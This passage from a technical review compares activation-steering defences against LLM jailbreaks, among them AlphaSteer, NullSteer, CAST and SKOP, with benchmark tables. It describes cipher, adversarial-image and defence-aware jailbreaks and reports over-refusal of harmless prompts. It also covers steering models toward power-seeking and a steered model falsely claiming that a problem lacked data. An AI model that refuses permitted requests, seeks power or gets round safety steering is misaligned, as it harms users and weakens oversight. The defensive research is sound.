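The plain vector achieved its perfect record against attacks in Llama by making the model refuse almost everything. Llama answered only 4% of the safe XSTest questions. Qwen still answered 71.6% of them, but its accuracy fell from 67% to 2% on MATH500 and from 96% to 1% on GSM8K. Either it refused mathematics far more readily than safe questions that sound dangerous, or its text had degenerated. If its text had degenerated, some of the responses counted as successes against attacks may have been nonsense rather than refusals.

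Most of AlphaSteer's shortfall in Llama comes from the Cipher attacks, which hide the request in a code. The plain vector stopped all 100 of them, while AlphaSteer stopped 63. AlphaSteer stopped an average of 97.7% of the attacks in the other six families. In Qwen and Gemma, it stopped every Cipher attack, so the weakness depends on the model as well as the attack.

The formula is consistent with two explanations. Llama's activations on coded text may lie mostly in the protected subspace, leaving little for w to detect. Or much of each activation may remain after the projection but point away from the harmful examples in the regression. A higher λ would help in the first case but cause larger leaks. In the second case, the harmful examples would need to include coded requests. CAST stopped 67 of the same attacks and Surgical stopped 61, but with 100 prompts, these differences from AlphaSteer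 could be due to chance.

CAST scored zero on both mathematics tests in all three models because, according to Sheng and colleagues, its predefined condition classified the problems as malicious. It still answered between 76% and 94% of the safe XSTest questions, but its win rate on AlpacaEval fell from 50% to between 25% and 31%. A switch is risky because a prompt on the wrong side of the threshold receives the whole refusal vector, whereas a small error in w·h adds only a small part of it.

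But mathematics is easy to tell apart from jailbreaks, so CAST's complete failure on it may be due more to how CAST was set up than to conditional steering in general. *PatchBench* (Canesse, Le Bail and colleagues, 2026) later retested CAST and AlphaSteer with its own settings. *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering* (2025), whose method also multiplies a steering vector by a single number at each token, found that AlphaSteer had the worse trade-off in three models, with the largest gap in Qwen2.5-7B.

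### How close the harmless outputs came to staying the same

The individual utility tests show what "nearly zero" meant in practice. Each cell gives the score without steering and then with AlphaSteer.

| Test | Llama | Qwen | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| XSTest, safe questions answered (%) | 92.4 → 91.2 | 97.2 → 95.6 | 82.0 → 79.2 |
| AlpacaEval, win rate (%) | 50.0 → 48.1 | 50.0 → 48.1 | 50.0 → 48.5 |
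| MATH500, accuracy (%) | 45.0 → 46.0 | 67.0 → 65.0 | 44.0 → 43.0 |
| GSM8K, accuracy (%) | 81.0 → 84.0 | 96.0 → 95.0 | 79.0 → 79.0 |

The changes are small, and some are improvements. Llama's 3-point gain on GSM8K suggests that some of its outputs changed, since identical answers would have received identical scores, but it isn't evidence that refusal steering improves arithmetic. Gemma's answers may also have changed even though its score stayed at 79%, if as many problems went from wrong to right as from right to wrong.

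XSTest is the only one of the four benchmarks that tests over-refusal, and every model's score on it got worse. It has 250 safe questions, so the net losses are 3 questions in Llama, 4 in Qwen and 7 in Gemma. Each loss is small enough to be noise, but the leak should be largest on harmless prompts that sound dangerous, like these.

Sheng and colleagues also plotted the activations as they raised λ from 0 to 0.4. The activations of harmful prompts moved steadily in one direction, as they must when every added vector is a multiple of r, while those of harmless prompts stayed largely where they were. The plots reduce thousands of dimensions to two, so they could hide movement in the others. The lengths of the added vectors are better evidence, and they were much smaller for harmless prompts than for harmful ones. Across the strengths tested, utility held steady while the refusal of attacks rose.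 The other methods kept their utility only at low strengths.

This stability is unlikely to hold at every strength. The push on a harmless prompt is λ(w·h)r, which grows in proportion to λ unless w·h is exactly zero. When several layers are steered, a nonzero push at one layer also slightly changes the activation that reaches the next steered layer, whose matrix was computed to map the original activation to zero, not the changed one.

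### The price of a larger null space

The null-space ratio controls how much AlphaSteer relaxes the constraint. At a ratio of 0, P is zero and the model runs unsteered. At a ratio of 1, P is the identity matrix and nothing protects harmless prompts from steering.

Between these extremes, a higher ratio gives the regression more directions in which to detect harmful prompts, so w·h can come closer to 1 on more of those prompts. But the method adds directions in order of increasing eigenvalue, so each new one carries more of the harmless activations than the last. The regression doesn't account for this and uses whichever directions help it fit the harmful examples.

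In Llama, a ratio of 0.1 would leave about 410 directions for steering, the ones in which harmless activations are smallest. Leaks should be small there, but w could detect a harmful prompt only if its activation had a noticeable component along those directions. A ratio of 0.99 would still protect the roughly 41 dimensions in which harmless activations are largest, but the regression could use the rest of a harmless prompt's activation.

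At a ratio of 0.6, utility is nearly unchanged, but preservation isn't exact. With 14,900 protected prompts, even the smallest eigenvalues are generally above zero, so any ratio that allows steering also lets some of it reach the protected prompts. The effect is too small to change many answers on these four tests, but a more sensitive test could show a loss.

A nonlinear rule, such as the threshold in the three-dimensional example, might avoid part of this trade-off. Sheng and colleagues list AlphaSteer's restriction to a linear matrix as a limitation and mention small neural networks as an alternative. Such a rule would lose the closed formula, and any guarantee would have to come from the threshold or the training rather than from the null space. They also note that they did not study how well the method works across model sizes, as all three of their models have between 7 and 9 billion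 parameters.

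## Tests of null-space steering on other models and prompts

Sheng and colleagues tested AlphaSteer on three text models of similar size, using benchmarks they chose. Other researchers have since tried null-space steering on models that accept images, on harmless prompts written to resemble harmful ones, and with a protected set of a few dozen sentences. Their results give some idea of whether protection measured on one sample of prompts holds on another.

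### Models that read images

A vision-language model turns an image into a sequence of vectors, joins them to the vectors for the text prompt and feeds the result to an ordinary language model. Attackers can therefore use the image as well as the text. They can adjust the image's pixels, often too slightly for a person to notice, until the model answers a request it would otherwise refuse.

Zhu, Zhu and colleagues applied AlphaSteer's construction to three vision-language models and called the result NullSteer (*Principled Steering via Null-space Projection for Jailbreak Defense in Vision-Language Models*, 2026). The protected set consists of harmless image-text pairs, and the projection P works as before. This is not an independent test, because Junfeng Fang worked on AlphaEdit, AlphaSteer and this paper.

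NullSteer changes the regression used to compute what is added to harmful activations. Each harmful example gets its own target instead of a single refusal vector r. The target is the model's activation when it refuses the same adversarial image under a different query. The added vector can therefore vary in direction as well as size, and the map no longer reduces to (w·h)r.

NullSteer also adds a term to the regression, β‖Δ̃PH_m − V‖², which is meant to suppress harmful content. Zhu and colleagues mask the most salient parts of each adversarial image, record how the activation changes, and collect the changes in a matrix V, which should represent that content. As printed, however, the term is smallest when the added vectors equal V, which would strengthen the harmful content. This makes little practical difference. In MiniGPT-4, 7.32% of jailbreaks succeeded with the term and 8.36% without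 it, a difference of about one prompt in the 110 tested.

The table gives results for images whose pixels could be changed by any amount. Each cell lists the scores with no defence, with ASTRA (an adaptive steering method without a null-space constraint) and with NullSteer. MM-Vet and MMBench test general understanding of images.

| Measure (%) | MiniGPT-4 13B | LLaVA-v1.5 13B | Qwen2-VL 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
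| Jailbreaks that succeeded | 53.6 / 9.1 / 7.3 | 53.6 / 12.4 / 10.3 | 76.4 / 15.5 / 13.3 |
| Toxicity of the output | 52.1 / 4.5 / 2.9 | 85.4 / 25.1 / 22.4 | 53.4 / 0.07 / 0.05 |
| MM-Vet | 19.4 / 20.6 / 21.1 | 32.6 / 30.6 / 31.2 | 49.1 / 48.7 / 49.0 |
| MMBench | 35.9 / 35.8 / 36.3 | 72.9 / 73.2 / 73.6 | 78.0 / 78.7 / 78.8 |
| XSTest, safe questions | 87.6 / 87.6 / 87.8 | 98.0 / 98.8 / 98.8 | 73.6 / 74.0 / 74.5 |

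NullSteer stopped most of the attacks, and its utility scores stayed within 1.7 points of the undefended models'. But ASTRA's utility scores were within 0.7 points of NullSteer's throughout, so a null-space constraint was not necessary to preserve utility this well.

Another experiment suggests that the projection did little. Zhu and colleagues varied the number of protected activations in MiniGPT-4 and LLaVA, and utility stopped improving at about eight. Activations in these models have 5,120 entries, so eight of them leave an exact null space of at least 5,112 dimensions. Projecting onto that space can protect the eight activations exactly, but the projection is almost the identity matrix, as AlphaEdit's was in Llama 3 8B. Perhaps utility held up because adversarial images produce activations unlike those of ordinary images, so a regression fitted to the adversarial activations would respond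 weakly to others.

The defence carried over unevenly to other attacks. Zhu and colleagues fitted the map to images whose pixels had changed by at most 16 out of 255, then tried jailbreaks that used only text. NullSteer cut their success rate from 58.2% to 8.2% in MiniGPT-4 and from 92.7% to 13.5% in LLaVA, but only from 81.8% to 28.6% in Qwen2-VL. Generated pictures with harmful text written on them succeeded against Qwen2-VL 61.3% of the time without a defence and 38.5% with NullSteer.

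Attackers who know about the defence can also design images to get around it. On MiniGPT-4, with pixel changes of up to 64 steps, 19.3% of attacks designed with full knowledge of NullSteer got past it, compared with 13.6% of ordinary attacks.

### Harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones

Leaks should be largest on harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones. Canesse and colleagues built PatchBench, published in October 2026, to test such prompts. PatchBench shares no authors with AlphaSteer.

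They collected 27,870 prompts from 37 public jailbreak datasets and removed duplicates, malformed prompts and prompts with weak harmful intent, which left 15,314. They ran these on eight open-weight models. For each model they kept 50 prompts that had drawn a harmful answer someone could act on, so that the steering always had a real failure to correct.

Mistral Large, another language model, then wrote 29 variations on each of these prompts. Nineteen make the same harmful request with different wording, spelling, punctuation, capitalisation or language. Five are harmless prompts with the same structure, such as an innocent question in the same multiple-choice layout. The last five reuse the harmful words in a harmless context.

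PatchBench reports two scores, both averaged over the 50 failures:

- The Harmful Neighbour Correction Score (HNCS) is the percentage of the 20 harmful prompts, meaning the original and its 19 variants, that the steered model refuses.
- The Benign Neighbour Preservation Score (BNPS) is the percentage of the 10 harmless prompts that the steered model does not refuse.

BNPS is a lenient measure of preservation, because an answer that has become wrong or incoherent still counts as preserved if it isn't a refusal.

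Canesse and colleagues compared AlphaSteer with three other methods. AST adds a fixed refusal vector for every prompt, and CAST adds the same vector only for prompts that meet a condition. AdaSteer adjusts the strength of two vectors according to where the prompt's activation lies. The table also shows accuracy on MMLU.

| Model | Score | Unsteered | AlphaSteer | AdaSteer | AST | CAST |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
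| Qwen2.5-3B | HNCS | 40.1 | 92.5 | 87.9 | 95.6 | 82.5 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | BNPS | 98.6 | 94.2 | 84.4 | 66.8 | 82.4 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | MMLU | 66.5 | 61.6 | 64.0 | 45.7 | 63.1 |
| Mistral 7B | HNCS | 32.2 | 73.2 | 77.2 | 89.9 | 67.5 |
| Mistral 7B | BNPS | 99.2 | 95.8 | 96.0 | 63.2 | 91.4 |
| Mistral 7B | MMLU | 62.0 | 51.7 | 50.2 | 40.4 | 60.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | HNCS | 31.2 | 87.7 | 88.5 | 88.4 | 81.5 |
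| Llama 3.1 8B | BNPS | 97.1 | 73.8 | 65.3 | 47.8 | 70.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | MMLU | 68.3 | 65.8 | 62.5 | 62.1 | 68.2 |
| Gemma 3 4B | HNCS | 18.2 | 65.8 | 87.6 | 87.1 | 58.5 |
| Gemma 3 4B | BNPS | 98.8 | 94.8 | 86.7 | 28.4 | 76.8 |
| Gemma 3 4B | MMLU | 58.4 | 48.2 | 54.4 | 41.2 | 57.9 |

PatchBench's abstract reports that general ability can remain nearly unchanged while over-refusal on nearby harmless prompts is severe. CAST shows this most clearly, losing 0.07 points on MMLU but 26 on BNPS in Llama, and 0.52 points on MMLU but 22 on BNPS in Gemma.

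AlphaSteer fits that description only in Llama, where scores fell by 2.5 points on MMLU and 23 on BNPS. In the other three models, it lowered scores on nearby harmless prompts by only 3 to 4 points but did more damage to general ability. MMLU fell by 4.9 points in Qwen and by about 10 in Mistral and Gemma. Testing only the nearby prompts would have missed most of this damage.

Sheng and colleagues tested AlphaSteer on the same Llama model, and the share of safe XSTest questions the model answered fell by only 1.2 points. But XSTest questions mostly sound dangerous because of their words, so a test built on them would hardly have detected the over-refusal found with PatchBench. This over-refusal came mainly from harmless prompts that shared the structure of a harmful request. AlphaSteer caused little over-refusal on harmless prompts that shared harmful words. Each kind makes up half of BNPS,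 so if the loss on prompts with shared words were close to zero, the loss on prompts with shared structure would be about 47 points.

The method's geometry may explain this. If a layout is rare among the protected prompts and common among the harmful ones, P may leave it in place and the regression can use it as a sign of harm. Canesse and colleagues built their protected set from Alpaca, which contains ordinary instructions, and COCONOT, a dataset about when models should decline a request. They chose neither to match the structure of the harmful prompts. However, AdaSteer and CAST also lost more than 25 points of BNPS in Llama. Each model has its own 50 failures, and the harmless neighbours of Llama's failures may simply be harder to tell apart from them.

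The same weakness appeared in Llama-4-Scout, a much larger model with 109 billion parameters. AlphaSteer raised HNCS from 18.0 to 79.7, more than any other method, but it lowered BNPS from 98.6 to 74.8, the lowest of the four.

How Canesse and colleagues chose the settings may explain why performance on MMLU suffered more than on the neighbouring prompts in three of the models. They picked AlphaSteer's strength by its average success on separate prompts of the same kinds as those in the test, including both kinds of harmless neighbour but not MMLU. This method penalised strengths that caused over-refusal on harmless neighbours, but not strengths that damaged answers to academic questions. The strengths also differed widely. In Mistral, AlphaSteer's was 1.3, so a prompt that the map fully classed as harmful received 1.3 times the refusal vector at each steered layer, and any leak grew by the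 same factor.

AlphaSteer was also less effective against harmful prompts than in its original tests, where it stopped 93 to 98% of attacks. Its HNCS was 92.5 on Qwen but only 65.8 on Gemma, so Gemma still answered about a third of the harmful prompts. Across the four smaller models, AlphaSteer had the highest average BNPS, at 89.7, and the second-lowest average HNCS, at 79.8.

These averages changed fairly little when GPT-4o wrote the neighbouring prompts instead of Mistral Large. With the new prompts, AlphaSteer's average BNPS was 89.8 and its average HNCS 81.2. Scores in individual models changed more. AlphaSteer's HNCS rose by 9 points in Mistral and fell by 8 in Gemma, so small differences between methods in a single model mean little. The large loss in Llama remained, with a BNPS of 73.2 on the new prompts and 73.8 on the old ones.

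WildGuard, the classifier that labelled the responses, agreed with the majority of three human annotators on 92.6% of 202 examples. It missed 11 refusals and mistakenly labelled 4 other responses as refusals, so the true BNPS may be slightly lower than the table shows.

### A protected set of a few dozen sentences

*Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering*, first released in December 2025, tested AlphaSteer on a different task, reducing toxic language, and with far less data. Its own method, DSAS, multiplies the steering at each token by a gate

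g(h) = σ(θ·h + b)

where σ squeezes any number into the range between 0 and 1. When DSAS scales a fixed steering vector v, the activation becomes h + λg(h)v. AlphaSteer's map has nearly the same form, with w·h in place of the gate. The main difference is in the training. DSAS learns its gate by comparing toxic sentences with harmless control sentences, whereas AlphaSteer's regression uses only the harmful examples. The sigmoid σ is never exactly zero, so DSAS makes no promise of exact preservation.

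The experiment used 32 toxic sentences, 32 non-toxic ones as the target for steering and another 32 non-toxic ones as controls. For each method, the table gives the lowest toxicity score reached while perplexity on Wikipedia rose by at most 5% and MMLU fell by at most 3%.

| Method | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Gemma 2 2B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 25.5 | 18.5 | 29.4 |
| Fixed steering vector | 13.7 | 4.5 | 14.2 |
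| AlphaSteer | 11.4 | 6.9 | 16.3 |
| CAST | 11.5 | 14.1 | 11.1 |
| Fixed steering vector with DSAS | 8.6 | 3.5 | 9.8 |

AlphaSteer did worse than a fixed vector with no protection in two of the three models, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma. In Qwen2.5-7B, it had higher toxicity and a lower MMLU score than the fixed vector. The result for Gemma is less clear, because AlphaSteer lost only 0.2 points on MMLU, compared with 1.3 for the fixed vector.

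The paper argues that AlphaSteer does worse than DSAS because it overfits, since the number of parameters in its matrix grows with the square of the activation's length. That reasoning is not quite right, because the matrix reduces to w and r, and the detector w has only as many entries as the DSAS gate. DSAS is still less likely to overfit, because it fits its gate within only five directions.

The size of the protected set is probably a larger problem. Thirty-two activations span at most 32 of the 3,584 dimensions in Qwen2.5-7B, so they give no information about which of the remaining directions other harmless text uses. AlphaSteer's original protected set was over 400 times as large. The comparison therefore shows that null-space steering does badly with very little data, but not which method would do better with plenty.

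This version of AlphaSteer was also trained on average activations but applied to individual tokens. The original uses the activation at the last token of each prompt. Averaging over all tokens instead gave AlphaSteer more robust results, according to the paper, but a map that sends the average to zero may not send each token's activation to zero. Suppose a sentence has two tokens with activations (1, 1) and (1, −1). Their average is (1, 0), so the second axis counts as a null direction, even though the activations have components of 1 and −1 along it. Steering would push the two tokens in opposite directions, and these changes would cancel in the average.

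In AlphaSteer's original comparison, CAST scored zero on both mathematics tests. Here its MMLU score changed by at most 0.1 points in two of the three models, and in PatchBench it had the smallest MMLU loss in every model but Qwen. This supports the suspicion that the set-up of the original comparison caused the zero scores.

In one further experiment, preserving other behaviour almost perfectly removed most of the steering effect. The experiment used a version of DSAS that trains the gate and the steering together, with a penalty on any change to the control sentences' activations. In Qwen2.5-1.5B with a penalty weight of 1, toxicity fell from 25.5 to 12.4 and MMLU fell by 0.25 points. With a weight of 50, MMLU matched the unsteered model to two decimal places and perplexity differed by 0.01, but toxicity fell only to 23.1.

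### How well ordinary steering keeps within limits

Some loss on new prompts is normal for any steering method, so the losses from null-space steering need a baseline for comparison, which Raj's November 2026 study provides. Besides the settings chosen to lose at most 3 points on three benchmarks, Raj tested settings chosen with limits of 1 and 5 points. A setting passed if, on new questions, it still produced the intended change in behaviour and stayed within its limit, both judged at the pessimistic end of a 95% confidence interval.

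| Permitted loss | Settings with any steering | Behaviour still changed | Loss still within limit | Survived both tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 24 of 56 | 23 | 9 | 9 (37.5%) |
| 3 points | 55 of 56 | 48 | 44 | 40 (72.7%) |
| 5 points | 56 of 56 | – | – | 43 (76.8%) |

With the 1-point limit, the best permitted strength was zero, meaning no steering, in 32 of the 56 cases. Only nine of the other 24 stayed within the limit on new questions. The intended effect carried over to new questions much more reliably. Across all settings with any steering, the average change in behaviour was 0.125 on the questions used for selection and 0.124 on new ones.

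Part of the failure at 1 point is statistical, as Raj acknowledges. Suppose steering changes whether the answer is right on 5% of 1,500 questions, half in each direction. Accuracy stays the same, but the confidence interval for the change extends about 1.1 points below zero, so the setting fails. Picking the strongest setting that passes adds to the problem, because it favours settings that passed by luck. A model whose answers had not changed at all would pass every time, because there would be no variation to estimate. The strict test is therefore a reasonable check for something close to exact preservation, and ordinary steering mostly failed it.

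AlphaSteer's results in PatchBench look no better against these limits. Its MMLU losses ranged from 2.5 to 10.3 points, so no model met the 1-point limit and only Llama met the 3-point limit. The comparison is unfair to AlphaSteer in one respect, because Raj chose each steering strength to protect MMLU and Canesse and colleagues did not. But a null-space constraint is supposed to protect harmless prompts without such tuning.

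A broader comparison, *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, October 2026), tested 23 methods on two sizes of Gemma 2. The task was to make the model express a given concept in its answers, with 500 concepts in all. The paper's test suite, SteerScope, scores how clearly the concept appears from 0 to 2 and measures eleven side effects, including changes in fluency, mathematical ability, social bias and resistance to jailbreaks.

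No activation steering method made the models express the concepts more clearly than a well-written prompt did without causing larger side effects overall. A-PSR, one of the strongest methods, raised the concept score by 1.2 points in the smaller model and 1.3 in the larger one, but the eleven side-effect measures worsened on average by 11% and 12% of their range, respectively. Like AlphaSteer, A-PSR varies its steering strength with the activation at each token, so this kind of adjustment does not by itself prevent side effects.

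SteerScope also tested whether the effects carry over to new prompts by fixing each method's strength and switching from English instructions to Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish. For a difference-in-means vector in the smaller model, the gain in concept expression fell only from 0.314 to 0.309. But the loss of relevance to the instruction grew from 0.27 to 0.61 points out of 2, and the loss of fluency from 0.26 to 0.58. Of the 13 methods with a large enough effect in English, 11 reduced relevance more in the other languages and 9 reduced fluency more. As in Raj's study, the intended effect transferred to new prompts more reliably than the limits on side effects did.

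The suite did not include AlphaSteer, and its task differs from refusal steering. Yang and colleagues wanted the concept to appear in every answer, so the side effects they report occur with steering fully on. SteerScope's results therefore indicate what side effects to expect when a null-space map steers a prompt it should have left unchanged.

Prompting does not outperform steering on every task, either. Zhu and colleagues compared NullSteer with a defence that uses the system prompt to remind the model to behave safely. When attackers could change an image's pixels without limit, 43.6% of jailbreaks succeeded against the prompt defence in MiniGPT-4 and 58.2% in Qwen2-VL, compared with 7.3% and 13.3% under NullSteer.

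## Query steering: what happens when attention is held fixed

Steering a model's attention queries tests exact preservation more directly than steering its activations does. A query affects the rest of the model only through the attention weights, which a short formula describes, so we can work out the condition under which a steering vector would leave everything unchanged. In *Don't Lose Focus*, Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik (2026) derived this condition, tested an approximate version of it and proposed a weaker constraint that keeps most of the control.

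### Queries, keys and attention weights

Attention is the step in each layer that brings in information from other tokens. Small units called heads carry it out in parallel, and Llama-3.1-8B has 32 of them in each of its 32 layers. From the activations, a head computes a query, a key and a value for every token. In this model, each of these vectors has 128 entries. The query and the keys determine how much each token counts, and the values are the information that the head passes on. (AlphaEdit's keys are different vectors, inside the feed-forward network.)

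Take one token with query q, and let k₁, k₂, … be the keys of the tokens up to and including it. The head gives token j the score

sⱼ = q·kⱼ / √m

where m is the number of entries, here 128. A function called softmax turns the scores into attention weights, which are positive and add up to 1:

aⱼ = exp(sⱼ) / (exp(s₁) + exp(s₂) + …)

The head's output is the weighted sum of the values, a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + …

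Suppose an attention head gives weight 0.8 to the price in a mathematics problem and 0.1 to each of two other tokens. Adding the same amount to all three scores leaves the weights unchanged, because it multiplies the softmax's numerator and denominator by the same factor. Adding 1.39 to only the second score quadruples that token's weight relative to the others. The weights become 0.62, 0.31 and 0.08, so the price loses weight even though its score stays the same.

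### Why exact preservation leaves no steering

Query steering comes from *DISCO* (Torop, Masoomi and colleagues, 2025). It takes the difference in means between queries on examples with and without a behaviour, and adds the resulting vector r to the head's queries:

q′ = q + λr

As with AlphaSteer, λ is the steering strength. The score of token j changes by λ(r·kⱼ)/√m, so the ratio between any two attention weights becomes

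aᵢ′/aⱼ′ = (aᵢ/aⱼ) × exp(λ r·(kᵢ − kⱼ)/√m)

The vector r therefore changes attention only through its dot products with differences between keys. The attention weights all stay the same if and only if r·(kᵢ − kⱼ) = 0 for every pair of tokens. Equivalently, r must be orthogonal to every centred key (the key minus the average key).

A vector that meets this condition preserves attention exactly, but it also has no steering effect. The query affects the head's output only through the attention weights, so if the weights stay the same, the output does too. If the condition holds at every steered head, the model's output is the same as it would be without steering.

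Torop and colleagues also added steering vectors to the values, which shifts a head's output by a fixed vector without changing that head's attention weights. A language model rated how strongly Llama-3.1-8B's answers expressed a desire for power, on a scale from 1 to 4. The average rating was 1.83 without steering, 2.54 with query steering and 2.98 with value steering. Holding a head's attention fixed therefore rules out query steering of that head, but not steering in general. However, value steering changes the head's output on every prompt, so it preserves little beyond the head's attention weights.

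In principle, a query vector could still steer some prompts and leave protected ones unchanged if it were orthogonal to the centred keys of the protected prompts but not to those of the target prompts. But a single prompt of 129 tokens can supply 128 independent centred keys, enough to span all 128 dimensions of a head, and the protected prompts that Luo and colleagues used average about 250 tokens. One ordinary prompt can therefore leave a head with no exact null space, while AlphaSteer's null space remains after a few thousand activations.

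The formulas above leave out rotary position embeddings, which both Llama and Gemma use. These rotate each query and key by an angle that depends on the token's position. If r is added before the rotation, its effect on a score also depends on how far apart the two tokens are, so r would have to be orthogonal to differences between the rotated keys. Torop and colleagues omit the rotation for brevity and note that their arguments extend to it with minor changes.

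### An approximate version also removed the steering

The argument so far does not rule out a vector that keeps attention nearly fixed by avoiding the directions in which keys vary most, but still steers the model through the remaining directions.

Luo and colleagues tested this with key-invariant projection, which adapts AlphaSteer's null-space projection to keys. They ran Llama-3.1-8B on a protected set of 4,000 prompts, 1,000 each from GSM8K, Alpaca, a test of everyday physical reasoning and a set of questions about long texts. For each head, they computed the covariance matrix of the centred keys and projected its leading eigenvectors out of the steering vector. Here too, the smallest eigenvalues are not exactly zero, so the projection is approximate.

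They then steered the model towards truthful answers on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. Removing directions that held as little as 20% of the key variance eliminated most of the steering effect. Utility recovered, as measured by the average score on GSM8K and two multiple-choice tests of science and common sense.

The algebra proves only that query steering has no effect when attention is held exactly fixed, but here even a loose constraint removed most of the steering effect. The directions in which keys vary most must therefore overlap heavily with the directions that steer, so the same shifts in attention produce much of the control and much of the damage.

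### Protecting the tokens that receive most attention

Luo and colleagues' remedy is to restrict only some shifts in attention. Most heads concentrate on a few tokens. In prompts of about 250 tokens, fewer than 30 typically receive 80% of a head's attention. They call the smallest set that reaches 80% the "focus tokens" and the rest the "tail tokens". Their method, Steering via Key-Orthogonal Projections (SKOP), is designed to stop attention from moving from focus tokens to tail tokens while allowing it to move within each group.

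For each head, SKOP records the focus and tail tokens at each step on the protected set, without steering. It then samples pairs of a focus token a and a tail token b from the same step, and averages the products of their key differences with themselves:

M = average of (k_a − k_b)(k_a − k_b)ᵀ

M is a second-moment matrix. A covariance matrix would subtract the average difference first, but that average is one of the main things that separates focus keys from tail keys, so SKOP keeps it. The matrix gives the damage to expect from a steering vector. When we steer with r at strength λ, the gap between the scores of a focus token and a tail token changes, and the average squared change is

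(λ²/m) rᵀMr

SKOP takes the eigenvectors of M with the largest eigenvalues, enough to account for 90% of the sum of all eigenvalues (the "energy"), and projects them out of r. The projected vector then replaces r.

SKOP projects the steering vector only in the 20% of heads with the highest risk scores, about 205 of Llama's 1,024, and steers the others with the original vector. A head's risk score is rᵀMr divided by the squared length of r, which measures how strongly the direction of r disturbs the gap between focus and tail. Most heads score near zero, and a small minority score much higher.

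SKOP works only because it stops at 90%. If r were exactly orthogonal to every difference between a focus key and a tail key, every focus token would have the same value of r·k as every tail token. All the tokens would then share one value, so attention could not shift, even within the focus set. An exact version of SKOP would therefore preserve attention exactly and steer nothing in the heads it covered.

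### Control and utility on Llama

Luo and colleagues compared SKOP with ordinary query steering on four behaviours and four tests of utility. The judge scored power-seeking, wealth-seeking and corrigibility from 1 to 4. Corrigibility here includes some preferences at odds with the model's usual helpfulness. The other scores in the table are percentages. The truthfulness score is the share of answers that were both true and informative, and each utility score is an average over the four steering tasks.

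| Measure | Unsteered | Query steering | SKOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power-seeking | 1.83 | 2.55 | 2.51 |
| Wealth-seeking | 1.71 | 2.06 | 2.10 |
| Corrigibility | 1.94 | 3.22 | 3.19 |
| Truthfulness (TruthfulQA) | 46.1 | 66.1 | 65.9 |
| Following instructions (IFBench) | 26.2 | 11.5 | 25.0 |
| Science questions (ARC) | 66.3 | 34.2 | 65.0 |
| Common sense (HellaSwag) | 70.5 | 38.3 | 65.2 |
| Mathematics (GSM8K) | 75.2 | 22.5 | 66.6 |

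SKOP kept 94% of the gain in power-seeking and at least that much on the other behaviours. Average utility fell by 33 points under ordinary query steering and by 4 under SKOP. SKOP's loss was about 1 point on science questions and 9 on mathematics.

The comparison puts ordinary steering at somewhat of a disadvantage, because Luo and colleagues chose the strength that steered best for each method, with no limit on the damage, and reused it on the utility tests. A weaker setting would have preserved more utility. But SKOP also did better when they varied the strength, λ. As λ rose, utility under ordinary steering fell steadily, to almost zero for wealth-seeking and corrigibility, while under SKOP it stayed fairly stable.

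The choice of judge does not seem to explain the result either. In a multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA, which needs no judge, accuracy rose from 72.0% to 84.4% with ordinary query steering and to 84.2% with SKOP.

SKOP protected utility better with some protected sets than with others. Under truthfulness steering, average utility was 55.5 with the mixed sample, compared with 59.6 for the unsteered model and 26.6 for steering without projection. The mixed sample includes GSM8K, which is also one of the four tests. When Luo and colleagues instead used 4,000 prompts from a single source, average utility was 52.4 with general instructions, 51.1 with mathematics and 42.7 with questions about long texts. Even the lowest of these scores is well above 26.6, so much of the structure that SKOP uses seems to be common to different kinds of text.

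### Answers that are correct but not unchanged

In one test, Luo and colleagues steered the model towards power-seeking at a fixed strength while it worked on 100 GSM8K problems. In one problem, a pizza delivery costs 15 dollars and the task is to find the total with a tip of one fifth. Under ordinary query steering, the model answered that "the cost of the pizza is not provided" and did not solve the problem. Such false claims appeared in 11% of its answers, compared with none without steering and 1% with SKOP. Accuracy was 75% without steering, 53% with ordinary steering and 70% with SKOP.

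We would expect false complaints about missing information if attention had moved away from the numbers in the problem. But these complaints can account for at most half of the 22 points of lost accuracy, so steering must also have caused other errors.

With SKOP, the model gives the correct total of 18 dollars for the pizza problem, but adds that precise financial transactions are a step towards strategic influence and wealth. The judge scored SKOP's answers to these mathematics problems at 2.43 for power-seeking, against 1.15 for the unsteered model. SKOP thus protects the model's ability to solve the problem, but is not designed to keep the answer unchanged. Unlike AlphaSteer, it steers on every prompt.

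### Longer prompts

The difference between the methods grew with the length of the prompt. Luo and colleagues hid a piece of information in a text and asked the model to retrieve it, while steering the model to put its whole answer in quotation marks. With 1,000 tokens, retrieval was almost perfect under every method. With 16,000 tokens, retrieval accuracy was 97.8% without steering, 88.2% with SKOP and 72.6% with ordinary query steering.

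SKOP also steered better on long prompts. At 16,000 tokens, the model used the quotation marks in 71.6% of its answers with SKOP and 36.4% with ordinary steering. At 1,000 tokens, ordinary steering did better, with 88.5% to SKOP's 84.6%. These results come from one formatting task on one model. SKOP also still lost almost 10 points of retrieval accuracy at the longest length.

### Which directions do the damage

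Focus tokens lost less attention under SKOP, as expected if the attention account is right. At a strength of 4 on the protected prompts, ordinary power-seeking steering moved at least 10 percentage points of attention away from the focus tokens in 31% of cases, compared with 10% under SKOP, where a case is one head at one step. On prompts about power-seeking, the figures were 29% and 13%.

A loss of focus is not always harmful, though. Das (2026), in *Inherited Heads*, used the same measure on a different intervention. To make Ultravox, an audio model built on Llama-3.1-8B, describe one chosen speaker out of six in a recording, Das raised the attention scores of that speaker's segment in 100 heads and lowered those of the other five speakers' segments. The model then described the right speaker in 98.7% of trials, although 75.8% of the combinations of head, recording and speaker lost at least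 a tenth of their focus attention.

About 41% of the attention that the chosen segment gained came from the attention sink, an early token that many heads attend to without drawing information about the input from it. The sink counts as a focus token whenever it receives enough attention, so part of the measured loss may not harm the model.

Luo and colleagues found stronger evidence about the cause by applying different parts of the steering vector to different heads. They steered Llama towards truthfulness at a fixed strength. In this table, utility is the average of the HellaSwag and GSM8K scores, and "risk heads" are the 20% of heads with the highest risk scores.

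| Steering | Truthfulness | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46.1 | 72.9 |
| Original vector in all heads | 65.6 | 29.3 |
| Original vector in risk heads only | 54.5 | 43.8 |
| Original vector in the other heads only | 58.2 | 56.6 |
| Original vector in all heads, shortened in risk heads to SKOP's length | 64.5 | 36.4 |
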